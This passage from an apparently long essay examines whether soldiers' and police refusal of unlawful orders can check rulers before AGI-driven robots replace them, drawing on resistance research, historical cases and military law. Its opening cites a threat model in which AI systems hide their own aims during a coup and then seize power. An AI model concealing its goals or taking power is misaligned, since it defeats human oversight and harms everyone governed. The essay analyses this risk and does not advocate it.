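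If Veitch is right that the machines will be unreliable, an autocrat who noticed the problem would keep his human guards, and the window would last longer. Forethought thinks people would be less likely to attempt a coup with systems that were obviously pursuing their own aims. If the systems hid their aims, Forethought thinks a coup might succeed for a time, until the machines took power for themselves. The ruler's subjects would gain nothing from his mistake, because by then no human soldiers would be in a position to refuse orders on their behalf.

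### Where the positions part

Both doubts could prove correct, since a plotter might need almost no soldiers to seize a capital a few years after AGI while the country still needed human miners and electricians half a century later. Whether the window deserves special effort then depends on five further questions, which divide those who want to use it, those who want to lengthen it and those who expect little from it:

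- Do soldiers and police refuse unlawful orders often enough for a ruler to fear it?
- Can training and law make them more likely to refuse?
- Would safeguards still restrain a ruler who no longer needed enforcers?
- Can governments build those safeguards before the window closes?
- Would public discussion of the window prompt autocrats to replace their soldiers sooner?

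## When soldiers and police have refused orders

The case for using or lengthening the window rests on the assumption that human enforcers restrain the rulers who depend on them. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and police, so this assumption can be checked against history, which partly supports it.

### The study of 323 campaigns

The best-known evidence is Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), which compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had visibly contributed to the result. Campaigns that relied mainly on protests, strikes and boycotts succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for armed campaigns.

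The study also recorded whether the security forces defected, counting only large-scale breakdowns in carrying out orders and not individual desertions. These breakdowns occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. Among nonviolent campaigns, the odds of success against failure were about 46 times higher when the security forces defected. At that ratio, odds of one to three without defection would correspond to about 15 to one with it. Defection made no statistically significant difference to violent campaigns.

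The figure of 46 is too large to take literally. It comes from only 94 campaigns and is probably so high because hardly any of the failed ones involved defections, so a few more failures with defections could shrink it a lot. Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns had no mass defection. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civil servants may have withdrawn their cooperation instead, as in many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe. AGI could replace civil servants early in the window, so campaigns might lose this route to victory first.

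Stephan and Chenoweth found that peaceful protest had no significant effect on whether soldiers defected, though they had expected it to make defection more likely. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, think such results are mixed because researchers group different kinds of disloyalty together. They find that nonviolent campaigns lead to more shirking, public criticism and withdrawal of support, while armed campaigns lead to more desertion and side-switching. A ruler could use machines to do the work of soldiers who shirk, but would still have to fight the ones who switched sides.

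The data also probably leave out many failed nonviolent campaigns, because historians notice wars and successful revolutions more than small protests that came to nothing. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, cites another scholar who found 13 missing campaigns in South America. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. Dworschak also reran the analyses in the 2011 book that grew out of the study. He found that the advantage of nonviolent over violent campaigns was not statistically significant in several of the models, and that adding a single failed nonviolent campaign could, on average, overturn the main result.

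Dworschak's criticism of the comparison between peaceful and armed campaigns also affects conclusions about refusal drawn from the same data. A protest that obedient police broke up on its first afternoon never became a campaign, so it is not in the data. Adding such protests would make refusal look much rarer, but also more decisive, because nearly all of them would be failures in which nobody had refused.

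### Fewer victories since 2010

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 65% of the time in the 1990s but less than 34% of the time after 2010. Armed campaigns did even worse, at 8%. The Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard's Ash Center estimates that about 90% of campaigns since 2010 have been defeated, but it counts only mass movements demanding democracy, so its figure is not directly comparable with Chenoweth's.

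Combining the older figures gives a rough measure of how often the check has worked. If 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded and 52% of those successes involved mass defection, about 28 in 100 campaigns won with the help of soldiers or police who stopped obeying. If defection still accompanies half the successes, the figure since 2010 is below 18 in 100.

Enforcers have usually been willing to kill some people. According to a Peace Science Digest summary of Chenoweth's work, 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 faced some lethal violence, compared with 80% between 1900 and 2006. Governments carried out mass killings less often, in 23% of nonviolent campaigns between 1955 and 2013.

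Chenoweth mainly blames the decline on the movements. The average campaign drew 2.7% of the population at its peak in the 1990s and 1.3% after 2010, and organisers came to rely more on street demonstrations and less on strikes. *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion* (Cebul, 2025) gives more weight to governments, which have become better at finding and stopping dissidents early. If the police arrest the organisers before a crowd forms, soldiers are never ordered to confront one and so have no such order to refuse. The two explanations overlap because early arrests also keep crowds small. AI surveillance would make such arrests easier.

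### Soldiers who wait to see who is winning

Soldiers may defect because the ruler is already losing, and Stephan and Chenoweth's data cannot rule this out. They counted any defection up to the end of a campaign, so a general who changed sides the night before the president fled counted the same as one who refused the first order to shoot. They acknowledge that their design does not track the order of events and so cannot establish causes.

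Other research suggests that soldiers do calculate in this way. *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (Nepstad, 2013) lists ten influences on mutiny and identifies two as particularly important. One is whether the troops receive economic or political benefits from the regime. The other is whether they see the regime as fragile, which they judge partly from how foreign governments react.

If soldiers defect only once the opposition has won, the figure of 46 greatly exaggerates the effect of defection. But even opportunistic soldiers may decide the outcome, because a regime that looks doomed can recover if everyone keeps obeying. Officers act partly on guesses about what other officers will do, which robots would not make, and those guesses can bring the regime down. The criticism does mean that human enforcers restrain a ruler mostly when he already looks weak.

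### Leipzig and Beijing, 1989

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, East Germany. Armed police, soldiers and factory militias were waiting, and many marchers feared a massacre like the one in Beijing four months earlier, but nobody fired. Six well-known local people, including the conductor Kurt Masur and three party officials, had called publicly for calm. The crowd was far bigger than the authorities had expected, and the local commanders, who had no clear instructions from East Berlin, pulled their men back. Soviet troops stationed nearby stayed in their barracks.

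The leaders never gave a final order to shoot in Leipzig, so hardly anyone had to disobey one, although some militiamen had failed to turn up. The leaders could not be sure who would carry out the order, and Moscow would not rescue them if it went wrong. Fear of refusal can therefore restrain a government without producing any defections for researchers to count.

In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law. The party expelled him and a military court sentenced him to five years in prison. His army went in under other officers, alongside units from across the country, and on the night of 3 June and the following morning the troops killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

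In May, crowds blocked the first columns of troops, and some soldiers talked with them for hours. The leaders withdrew those troops, kept them away from the public, and then sent them back with orders to clear the way. The leaders had decided to use force and could replace a general within days.

A simple model shows why Xu's refusal spread so little. Suppose ten commanders can see what the others do. The first will refuse whatever happens, the second will refuse once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up refusing. If the ruler replaces just the second commander with a loyalist, only the first refuses.

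The size of the job also affects whether refusals can stop a ruler. Suppose each brigade has a 70% chance of refusing, independently of the others, and a ruler needs one brigade out of five to clear a square. He will find one 83% of the time. Now suppose each brigade has only a 30% chance of refusing, but the uprising has spread and he needs 40 brigades out of 50. He will get them about 8% of the time. China's leaders faced protests in many cities, but they needed the army to retake only the capital.

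### Tunisia and Bahrain, 2011

Tunisia's president, Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, ruled through his police and kept the army small and poorly funded. When protests spread in the winter of 2010–11, the police shot demonstrators. The army, once deployed, mostly did not, and in some places soldiers stood between the police and the crowds. The army had received little from Ben Ali and could expect to do at least as well without him. According to a popular story, the army's chief, Rachid Ammar, refused an order to fire, but later accounts cast doubt on whether he received one. On 14 January 2011 the head of a police anti-terrorism unit detained relatives of the president's wife at the airport on his own initiative, and Ben Ali left the country that evening.

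Bahrain's royal family is Sunni and most of its subjects are Shia. The monarchy had built overwhelmingly Sunni security forces, with many recruits from Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen. A recruit from Pakistan had no relatives among the protesters and might lose his job, his home and his right to stay if the monarchy fell. In March 2011 about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 Emirati police arrived to support the government, a sign that the monarchy would not fall. The security forces cleared the protesters' camp, and no significant part of them changed sides.

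Neu (2018) asks why the Egyptian military abandoned its president that same winter while Bahrain's stood by its king. Recruitment explains much of the Bahraini military's loyalty. The king could also rely on the Saudi troops, and few rulers can get enforcers from abroad. Robots could make such help quicker to send and easier to sustain.

### From Seoul to Tehran, 2024–2026

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the legislators out and that he had not done so. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided hurting anyone. Legislators climbed the fence, and about two and a half hours after the declaration they voted to end martial law. Hardly any soldiers openly mutinied, but their half-hearted effort gave the legislators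 the short delay they needed.

On 8 September 2025, police in Kathmandu, Nepal, shot into a crowd of mostly young protesters. Police killed at least 19 people across the country that day. The next day crowds burned the parliament building and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. The army had not used its full force to save him. It then took over the streets and helped arrange talks that led to an interim government under Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. As in Tunisia, the police obeyed orders, the killings drew more people into the protests, and the army declined to crush the protests.

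Police often do fire when ordered, and the refusals that bring governments down tend to come from soldiers, whom rulers call in last. Proposals to slow the automation of police but not of armies could therefore fail to protect soldiers' ability to refuse orders, the more valuable check on rulers.

In October 2025, an elite army unit in Madagascar announced that it would not shoot protesters. Within days the president fled and the unit's colonel took his place. The soldiers probably saved lives, but the protesters had not asked for a military ruler. By withholding force, soldiers can both protect a crowd and choose the next government.

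No sizeable unit of Iran's security forces is known to have changed sides during the protests that began in late December 2025. The protests started over the collapse of the currency and turned into demands for an end to the regime. In January 2026 the government cut off the internet, and its forces killed more than 3,000 people by its own count and many more according to human rights groups. Iran has long kept a Revolutionary Guard alongside its regular army, as well as the Basij militia, whose members live in the neighbourhoods they police. Commanders in these forces could expect prison or worse if the regime fell. A government with forces like these can kill thousands of people and survive the protests.

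### How rulers already get round the check

Rulers have ways of making refusal less likely, and none of them needs a robot.

One way rulers guard against refusal is to recruit people who have little in common with the crowd. Bahrain used foreigners. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein created a Special Republican Guard in Iraq from Sunnis, loyal tribes and men from his home town, and put his younger son in charge. Chin, Song and Wright (2022), in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, describe this as tying the guards' fate to the ruler's, since they knew they would lose everything if he fell. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* points out that autonomous weapons would offer rulers, on a large scale, the same benefits as recruiting outsiders.

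Governments can also make defection less likely by keeping several forces that can watch and fight one another. According to Peace Science Digest, summarising an earlier study by Dworschak, the likelihood of defection in an average country falls from 76% to 14% when its security forces go from minimally to moderately specialised. Specialists in crowd control expect to face crowds, and the government can keep ordinary conscripts away from them.

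Money and housing also keep officers obedient. In Syria, middle-ranking officers depended on the army for their homes and had few prospects outside it. Chin and colleagues think these officers therefore saw the protesters of 2011 as a personal threat. Rulers have also punished relatives. In 1941 Stalin ordered the arrest of the families of officers who deserted to the enemy or surrendered. An officer willing to go to prison himself, as Xu was, might still obey to protect his children.

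Chin and colleagues tested whether dictators benefit from personally controlling their security forces. They scored dictatorships from 1946 to 2010 on five signs of such control, including purging officers for disloyalty and keeping a personal paramilitary group. Major nonviolent uprisings began in 3.8% of the years studied. A typical rise in personal control (one standard deviation) lowered that risk by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points, more than a third. When uprisings did occur, personally controlled forces were more violent, especially in the first year, and democracy was less likely to follow. In Belarus, the president's eldest son had sat on the body that coordinates the security services. During the protests of 2020–21, police there arrested at least 30,000 people, and the security forces did not split.

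But these methods can backfire. Neu (2021) studied nonviolent campaigns against dictators from 1950 to 2011 and found that a ruler's personal control of the forces made military disloyalty more likely. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, reports the same for rulers who used a broad range of measures to protect themselves from their own forces. Both findings seem to contradict the Belarusian example. Chin and colleagues suggest an explanation that would reconcile them, which is that favoured units stay loyal while neglected ones have little to lose and may leave. The armed forces of Syria, Libya and Yemen split in this way in 2011, and their rulers kept enough soldiers to go on killing as the countries slid into civil war.

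Generals chosen for loyalty, for example because of family ties, also tend to be less competent. Chin and colleagues note that this matters little against unarmed crowds but can be disastrous against a foreign army. With reliable robots, a ruler would not have to choose between loyalty and competence. The first robots might still cause him trouble, because giving them to a palace guard would create the same resentment in the rest of the army, whose soldiers could see that the robots would replace them next.

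### When refusal protects people least

Human enforcers are most likely to stop a ruler when his survival is in doubt and he needs many units at once, drawn from the whole population, to shoot unarmed people like themselves. These conditions seldom occur together. Chin and colleagues report that nearly 60% of autocratic regimes have never faced a major nonviolent campaign. Some of those rulers may have governed more gently because they did not trust their troops, but the finding that loyal forces deter protest suggests that in many cases people were too afraid to protest.

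Refusal is a weaker check on arrests than on massacres. An officer who would not fire into a crowd may still detain one organiser at home, with a warrant, and go on to the next address. Each of the thousands of arrests in Belarus required little of the officer who made it. Soldiers and police are also less likely to refuse orders that look legal or that target a despised minority or an armed group.

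The check that soldiers and police provide by refusing orders is weakest where a dictator has had years to choose the officers and they expect revenge if he falls. It is stronger where officers expect to keep their careers under the next government. Garrido and Roncken (2020) found that officers in Ecuador and Bolivia who withdrew support from presidents suffered no consequences, and that earlier cases had made Ecuador's forces feel protected. Expecting no punishment makes it easier for officers to refuse a bad order, but also to remove an elected president.

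Democracies have an advantage because their officers usually expect to outlast any one leader, as South Korea's did. But an elected leader who wants to stay in power can avoid giving them orders they might refuse. He can replace judges, pressure broadcasters and prosecute rivals one at a time without needing soldiers to fire. A coup would require only a few battalions, which he could spend years choosing.

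## Can the habit of refusing unlawful orders be strengthened?

A ruler would find it harder to assemble a few loyal battalions if most officers were ready to refuse unlawful orders. The law in many countries already requires soldiers to refuse the worst orders, but researchers know little about how to get them to do it.

### What soldiers and police must refuse

A soldier commits an offence by disobeying a lawful order and, in many legal systems, by carrying out a manifestly unlawful one. If an order is unlawful but not obviously so, a soldier who obeys it usually has a defence, while one who refuses risks being convicted if a court does not agree that it was unlawful.

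American military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is "a patently illegal order, such as one that directs the commission of a crime", according to lawyers quoted in Rizzo's *Judge halts Hegseth’s bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message*. If a soldier refuses, a military judge decides afterwards whether he was right. Michael New, an army medic, refused in 1995 to wear United Nations insignia on a mission to Macedonia because he thought the order was illegal. A court-martial gave him a bad-conduct discharge, and the highest military court upheld it. But prosecutors can also charge troops who obey a manifestly unlawful order, as Minnesota Lawyer (2025) explains, and soldiers are heavily conditioned to obey but taught little about legal nuance.

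Germany gives soldiers more room to refuse orders. Under section 11 of its Soldiers Act, a soldier must not carry out an order that would make him commit a crime. If he obeys, he is guilty only if he knew it was a crime or if that was obvious from what he knew. He may also refuse an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose, even if obeying it would not be a crime. If he refuses a binding order because he mistakes it for one of these, the law excuses him only if he could not have avoided the mistake and could not reasonably have been expected to file a complaint instead.

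German courts have also protected a soldier's freedom of conscience. Major Florian Pfaff refused to work on military software because he feared it would support the Iraq war. A military court demoted him, but the Federal Administrative Court cleared him in 2005. In an automated army, many of the people whose refusal could matter would have jobs like his, away from the battlefield.

Israel's rule that soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders comes from a massacre. On 29 October 1956, border police shot dead nearly fifty Arab villagers from Kafr Qasim as they came home from work after a curfew that most of them had not heard about. A military court convicted eight men and rejected the defence that they had followed orders. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that unlawfulness flies like a black flag over a manifestly unlawful order, a test that soldiers can apply without a lawyer. All eight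 men had left prison by early 1960, which weakened the warning to others. Officers in neighbouring villages had similar orders on the evening of the massacre, but most of them let people go home. The court had not yet written its test, so it cannot explain their restraint.

Police officers who disobey usually risk their jobs, whereas soldiers risk prison. German police, like other civil servants, must report doubts about an order's legality to their superior and then to the next one up. If both uphold the order, the officer generally has to comply, but he can demand written confirmation, which may make a commander reconsider. Orders to use force leave little time for this, and for those orders German police follow nearly the same rule as soldiers. The UN's 1990 principles on police use of force, which are not binding, urge governments not to punish officers who refuse unlawful orders to use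 force.

### What soldiers say they would do

Charli Carpenter's Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty US troops about unlawful orders. The survey ran from 13 to 30 June 2025 (OpenVoiceNews, *U.S. Troops Navigate Duty Amid Illegal Orders*, 2025). About 80% understood that they had a duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even when ordered to violate them (UMass Amherst, 2025). Only 9% would obey any order (The College Fix, *Taking cue from congressional Dems, UMass scholars ponder legality*).

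The 80% figure would be accurate to within about three percentage points if the 818 soldiers were a random sample. But soldiers who agree to answer a university's questions about illegal orders may take the subject more seriously than those who decline. The university's summary also leaves out the wording of the question, which could matter a great deal. Asking soldiers whether they must disobey an unlawful order is close to testing whether they remember basic training, and fewer would probably say they would disobey their own commander in front of their own platoon.

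The lab also tested a small version of legal training by reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law. The reminder led to an 8 percentage point rise in the share who said they would disobey an order to do so. This suggests that information makes some difference, at least to answers given within minutes of hearing it. In a column quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Carpenter writes that whether troops would really disobey is "a murkier question".

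People can be very wrong about how they would behave under orders. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked psychiatrists how many people would keep giving electric shocks to a protesting stranger, up to the highest level, because an experimenter told them to. They guessed about one in a thousand. In the standard version of his experiment, 26 out of 40 participants did. The shocks were fake, and some participants later said they had suspected it, so the true figure may be lower, but it is very unlikely to be close to one in a thousand.

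### What might change their conduct

Realistic training is the obvious method to try first. Around the end of 2007, US Army doctors used film clips and group discussion to teach battlefield ethics to a brigade in Iraq. Afterwards, fewer soldiers reported needlessly damaging civilians' property, and more said they would report a comrade who mistreated a civilian. But the soldiers were describing their own behaviour, and the doctors had no untrained comparison group.

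Better evidence comes from the police in Louisville, Kentucky, who trained one division at a time in calming people down without force, so researchers could compare trained officers with those still waiting. Use of force fell by about 28%. Training can change what armed officers do, at least when their commanders want the change. Refusing a commander is much harder, and no one has run a comparable trial of training people to do it.

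An army could test this training during ordinary exercises. Suppose it trained 30 platoons to refuse unlawful orders and did not train another 30. Six months later, without warning, officers would give each platoon a plainly illegal order, such as to fire on actors playing unarmed demonstrators. If 30% of the untrained platoons and 60% of the trained ones refused, the difference would probably be large enough to rule out chance. The army should not keep the names of those who refused, since a later ruler could use them to decide whom to dismiss.

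In one of Milgram's variations, two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to continue, and only 4 of the 40 participants then went on to the highest shock. This is a reason to train whole units together, so that each soldier has seen the others refuse. The effect may need more than one person to refuse, since a partial replication published in 2009 found that a single refusal made little difference.

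In another variation, two experimenters disagreed about whether to continue, and every participant stopped. Independent legal advice could work the same way, because a lawyer who calls an order illegal gives the soldier a second authority to obey. This only works if the lawyer can disagree safely. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said he did not want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders. Fixed terms would make military lawyers harder to remove, and a phone line could connect soldiers to lawyers outside the chain of command. There is some demand for such advice. Senator Elissa Slotkin told The New York Times that serving troops had come to her worried about their own liability, according to Asia Times' *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (2025). No study has compared how often units with and without such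 advice refuse orders, and a platoon facing a crowd may have no time to call a lawyer.

Protection for refusers matters because soldiers can see what happened to those who refused before them, such as the Chinese general who went to prison in 1989. Police cases show how little a written rule can achieve without that protection. In Buffalo, New York, Cariol Horne intervened in 2006 when a colleague had a handcuffed man by the neck. The department fired her, and a judge did not restore her pension until 2021. Minneapolis adopted a policy in 2016 that required officers to stop colleagues from using excessive force, but in 2020 three officers failed to stop Derek Chauvin from killing George Floyd. These are single cases, and nobody has a good count of the times officers stepped in and nothing further happened.

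A stronger protection would excuse any soldier who refused an order to use force against civilians at home because of a reasonable but mistaken belief that it was unlawful. Armies would resist extending this to combat, where hesitation can get people killed. At home, a wrongful refusal usually does less harm, because commanders can send another unit.

The evidence is weakest for oaths. From 1934 German soldiers swore unconditional obedience to Adolf Hitler by name, and after the war some officers said that the oath had kept them from resisting him, a claim that also helped excuse them. American officers swear to support the Constitution, and enlisted soldiers swear to support it and to obey the president's orders in accordance with military law. Changing whom or what soldiers swear loyalty to costs nothing and may help an officer explain a refusal to himself and his colleagues, but no one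 knows whether it makes him more likely to refuse.

Recruiting from the whole population is better supported by the contrast between Bahrain's imported security forces and armies whose soldiers had relatives in the crowd. That evidence is about what soldiers did, though it comes from a few countries that differ in many other ways. Broad recruitment does little if a government posts soldiers far from home. In October 2025, President Trump sent members of the Texas National Guard to Illinois over its governor's objections, before the courts blocked their use there. Broad recruitment would be complemented by a rule that troops on domestic duty must come from the area or have the local government's consent.

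### The dispute over the 2025 video

On 18 November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or intelligence agencies, released a 90-second video telling troops that they can and must refuse illegal orders. They did not name a specific order. At the time, some US commanders and allied governments were questioning the legality of American strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs, and the administration was in court over its use of the National Guard in Democratic-led cities. The College Fix's article highlights that one of the six said she was not aware of any illegal orders.

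Two days later, Trump wrote that the video was "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!" and that each of the six should be arrested and tried, according to The Dispute Index's *Trump's 'Seditious Six' prosecution post and the lawmakers' replies* (2026). The FBI contacted the lawmakers to arrange interviews. Hegseth said the Pentagon investigated only Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, because he was the only one of the six formally retired from the military and so under its jurisdiction, according to Fox News' *Federal judge blocks Pentagon from demoting Mark Kelly over controversial military video*. In January 2026 Hegseth sent Kelly a letter of censure that said he had "counseled disobedience". Hegseth also began proceedings that could have reduced Kelly's retired rank and pension, and Kelly sued.

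On 10 February, a grand jury in Washington declined to indict the six. Two days later Richard Leon, a federal judge nominated by George W. Bush, barred Hegseth from enforcing the censure or continuing the proceedings. Leon said that federal courts had never applied the limits on active-duty troops' speech to retirees.

The government appealed, and at a hearing on 7 May two of the three appeal judges seemed ready to reject its case (Cole 2026, *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly*). Judge Nina Pillard remarked that the Naval Academy teaches every cadet what Kelly had said. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* reports that the government made two arguments: that Kelly's later criticism of military decisions showed he had really meant troops should disobey lawful orders, and that a retired officer who wants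 none of the military's obligations must give up its benefits. Just Security's *Lessons from the Pentagon’s Empty Case Against Mark Kelly* disputes that he encouraged troops to disobey legal orders, since he clearly spoke of illegal ones.

In mid-September the appeal was still pending and the injunction still in force, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026). On 12 November Trump asked on social media whether the six would ever be prosecuted, and the Justice Department did not say whether it would try again. Attorney General Todd Blanche said grand juries regularly decline cases under any administration. Joyce Vance, a former federal prosecutor, replied that no grand jury had refused her in 25 years, according to Chapman's *Blanche brushing off bungled plan to indict Dems outrages ex-prosecutor*. On 20 November Slotkin (2026)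 wrote in *It’s been 1-year since we made a 90-second video* that the six stood by what they had said.

The government never showed that the lawmakers had the law wrong, and two judges called what they said standard teaching. But Kelly won as a retiree, with a Senate seat and good lawyers. Leon's ruling leaves the military free to punish active-duty troops for comments it considers insubordinate, so a sergeant who posted the same video would have far less protection. None of these rulings involved a soldier who had refused an order. Soldiers who followed the case heard two appeal judges endorse the duty to refuse, but they also saw the government spend a year trying to punish people for describing that duty.

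### How refusal can go wrong

When one party's politicians promote the duty to refuse while the other party holds the presidency, troops may come to see refusal as a partisan act. In 2010 Terrence Lakin, an Army doctor, refused to deploy to Afghanistan because he doubted that Barack Obama had been born in the United States and could legally be president. He presumably believed he was defending the Constitution. A court-martial sentenced him to six months in prison and dismissed him from the Army. If soldiers refuse according to how they voted, a president can give unlawful orders to units full of his supporters, and a law-abiding president may face refusals from soldiers who voted against him.

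Teaching soldiers to refuse particular acts, whoever orders them, would reduce this danger. These acts could include shooting unarmed people and locking legislators out of their building. Both parties could agree on the list before knowing which president would test it, and military instructors could then teach it without seeming to take sides. By contrast, the 2025 video came from one party, criticised the sitting administration and gave no examples.

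Soldiers also misjudge legality, which is a serious problem because unlawful orders are rare. Suppose that one order in 1,000 is manifestly unlawful, and that soldiers recognise 90% of these but wrongly reject 1% of lawful orders. More than 90% of their refusals would then be mistaken. If they instead refused only when the illegality was glaring, they might catch 60% of unlawful orders and reject one lawful order in 10,000, and about 86% of their refusals would be correct. Courts therefore have good reason to require illegality as visible as Halevy's black flag.

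The drawback of this caution is that many steps towards dictatorship do not look criminal to the people who carry them out. Trump sent troops to Los Angeles in June 2025. A federal judge did not rule until September that they had illegally done police work, and an appeals court then suspended the ruling. The soldiers could not have settled that question themselves when they were ordered to deploy. Soldiers can refuse to take part in massacres or arrest legislators, but courts have to settle disputes over who may deploy them.

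A ruler can also dismiss officers who refuse, but the more common refusal is, the longer it takes to find one who will obey. If 30% of the available officers would refuse an order, he needs about 1.4 attempts on average. If 90% would refuse, he needs ten. At two days for each replacement, that takes about three days in the first case and twenty in the second. In a slow crisis he could wait the extra time and still succeed, but someone trying to shut a parliament tonight could not. The calculation assumes that he learns who will refuse only by giving the order. If AI could identify the willing 10% from their messages and service records, he would need one attempt.

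### What stronger refusal would buy before robots take over

Making enforcers more willing to refuse unlawful orders would mostly gain time during the window, because it stops helping once machines can replace those who refuse. The earlier example of a regime that needs 100,000 enforcers and employs 120,000 gives a rough measure. If 20% refused a terrible order, 96,000 would still obey, and the regime would need machines to do the work of 4,000 people. If training raised the share of refusers to 30%, only 84,000 would obey, and the machines would have to do the work of 16,000.

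Because of those ten percentage points, the regime needs enough machines to do the work of another 12,000 enforcers. If factories supply 20,000 a year and each does one person's work, that takes about seven months. If AGI has helped raise output to 200,000 a year, it takes about three weeks. Better training for soldiers therefore delays the regime much longer when robot production is slow, so people who favour training have a reason to support limits on production too. A ruler could also shrink his human force to its most loyal members, which would make both delays shorter.

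A seven-month delay might be worth little by itself, but a ruler who doubts that his troops will obey also has a reason to accept limits on his power in the meantime. Neither he nor his generals know how many soldiers would refuse an unlawful order. If soldiers train in public on a published list of forbidden acts, he has to consider that the training may have worked. There is little evidence that such training changes conduct, but the ruler has no better evidence than anyone else when he decides whether to risk his position on one order.

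As machines take over patrolling and guarding, the duty to refuse would also have to extend to remote operators, those who approve the use of force, and the technicians who load new software, because theirs will be the refusals that count. Many of them may be contractors, who can resign but have no training in recognising a criminal order and little reason to think the rule covers them. Armies could write the duty into contracts now and teach it to programmers with cases drawn from their own jobs, such as a request to remove a limit on firing at crowds. Pfaff's case suggests that courts in at least one country would already take such a refusal seriously.

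## Would the safeguards bind a ruler who no longer needs enforcers?

Teaching soldiers, operators and technicians to refuse unlawful orders can delay the day when refusal stops mattering, but cannot prevent it. The plan to use the window therefore needs safeguards that still work after that day. Most of the proposed safeguards are laws, and laws restrain rulers largely because people refuse to help break them. A law adopted during the window could lose its force once robots can replace those people, which is when the public would need it most.

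### A law with nobody behind it

James Madison raised the general problem in 1788, while arguing for the US Constitution. In *Federalist No. 48* he argued that it was not enough to write down the limits of each branch of government and trust these "parchment barriers". He cited Pennsylvania, where an official review had found that the legislature repeatedly ignored its constitutional limits.

Madison still saw some use in a bill of rights. In a letter to Thomas Jefferson that October, he wrote that if a government usurped power, its opponents could cite the document when they appealed to the community. The political scientist Barry Weingast modeled a similar idea in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). In his model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens, so he can rob one group and survive if the other stands by, but he falls if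 both resist. Neither group wants to resist alone, and citizens often disagree about what counts as an abuse. A constitution helps by settling in advance which acts both groups should resist.

In this model a constitution works by helping people act together, which makes no difference if the ruler would survive even when everybody resisted. In the earlier example, when machines did half the enforcement, a clear constitution might have helped refusals pass the 58% needed to stop the regime. Once machines did all the enforcement, even unanimous refusal would not stop it.

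The essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* argues that a group has power if it can coordinate and can also either fight or withhold work that the state needs. After AGI and capable robots, people might still be able to coordinate but have no effective weapons and no work the state needs. The essay points out that nothing would happen if every podcaster in the world went on strike. Liberal democracy might survive without needing its voters, but the essay calls that "a fragile arrangement" that would last mostly through inertia.

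The American South after the Civil War is a partial precedent. Acemoglu and Robinson use it as an example in their paper on the persistence of power, where they argue that an elite that loses formal power can invest more in actual power, through bribery, lobbying or violence, until it has cancelled much of the reform. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, after the state adopted new tests for voting. The Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids denying the vote because of race, was in force the whole time. But the federal government had stopped using troops to protect Black voters in the South in 1877 and did not send officials to register them in large numbers until 1965.

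The commitment problem therefore returns after the window closes. Extending the vote was believable partly because taking it back would have brought the crowds out again. If crowds no longer matter, an institution binds the ruler no more than a promise does. The institution in the earlier illustration was worth 10. If the ruler scraps it when the window closes after five payments, it is worth only about 4.1, the same as a bare promise. If it has a 50% chance of surviving, it is worth about 7.

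But the objection assumes that the machines obey the ruler, and some safeguards would determine whom they obey. A president who needs four other officials to approve an order before the robots move still needs people, though far fewer of them, and he needs them to authorize orders rather than enforce them. The objection defeats any safeguard that leaves him in command of the machines, but it defeats safeguards that deny him command only if he could take it later.

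### Forethought's reply

One reply is Forethought's claim that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. Forethought adds that scrapping shared control over AI would hurt other powerful people, who could resist, and that safeguards that impose little burden would last longer. A leader would have no good excuse for abolishing a security measure that barely slows anyone down.

Forethought suspects that many power-seekers are opportunists, who would act if they happened to have the means but would not spend years acquiring them. If, for example, 80% were opportunists, and removable safeguards stopped 90% of them but only 10% of the determined ones, attempts would still fall by 74%.

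The argument about opportunists supports keeping anyone from getting an obedient robot army, but it gives little reason to expect restraint from someone who already has one. Once a leader has such an army, the opportunity never goes away, and a 2% chance of giving in to temptation each year becomes a 45% chance within 30 years.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The claim about suppliers' terms was tested in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had supplied US defence agencies since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told it to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

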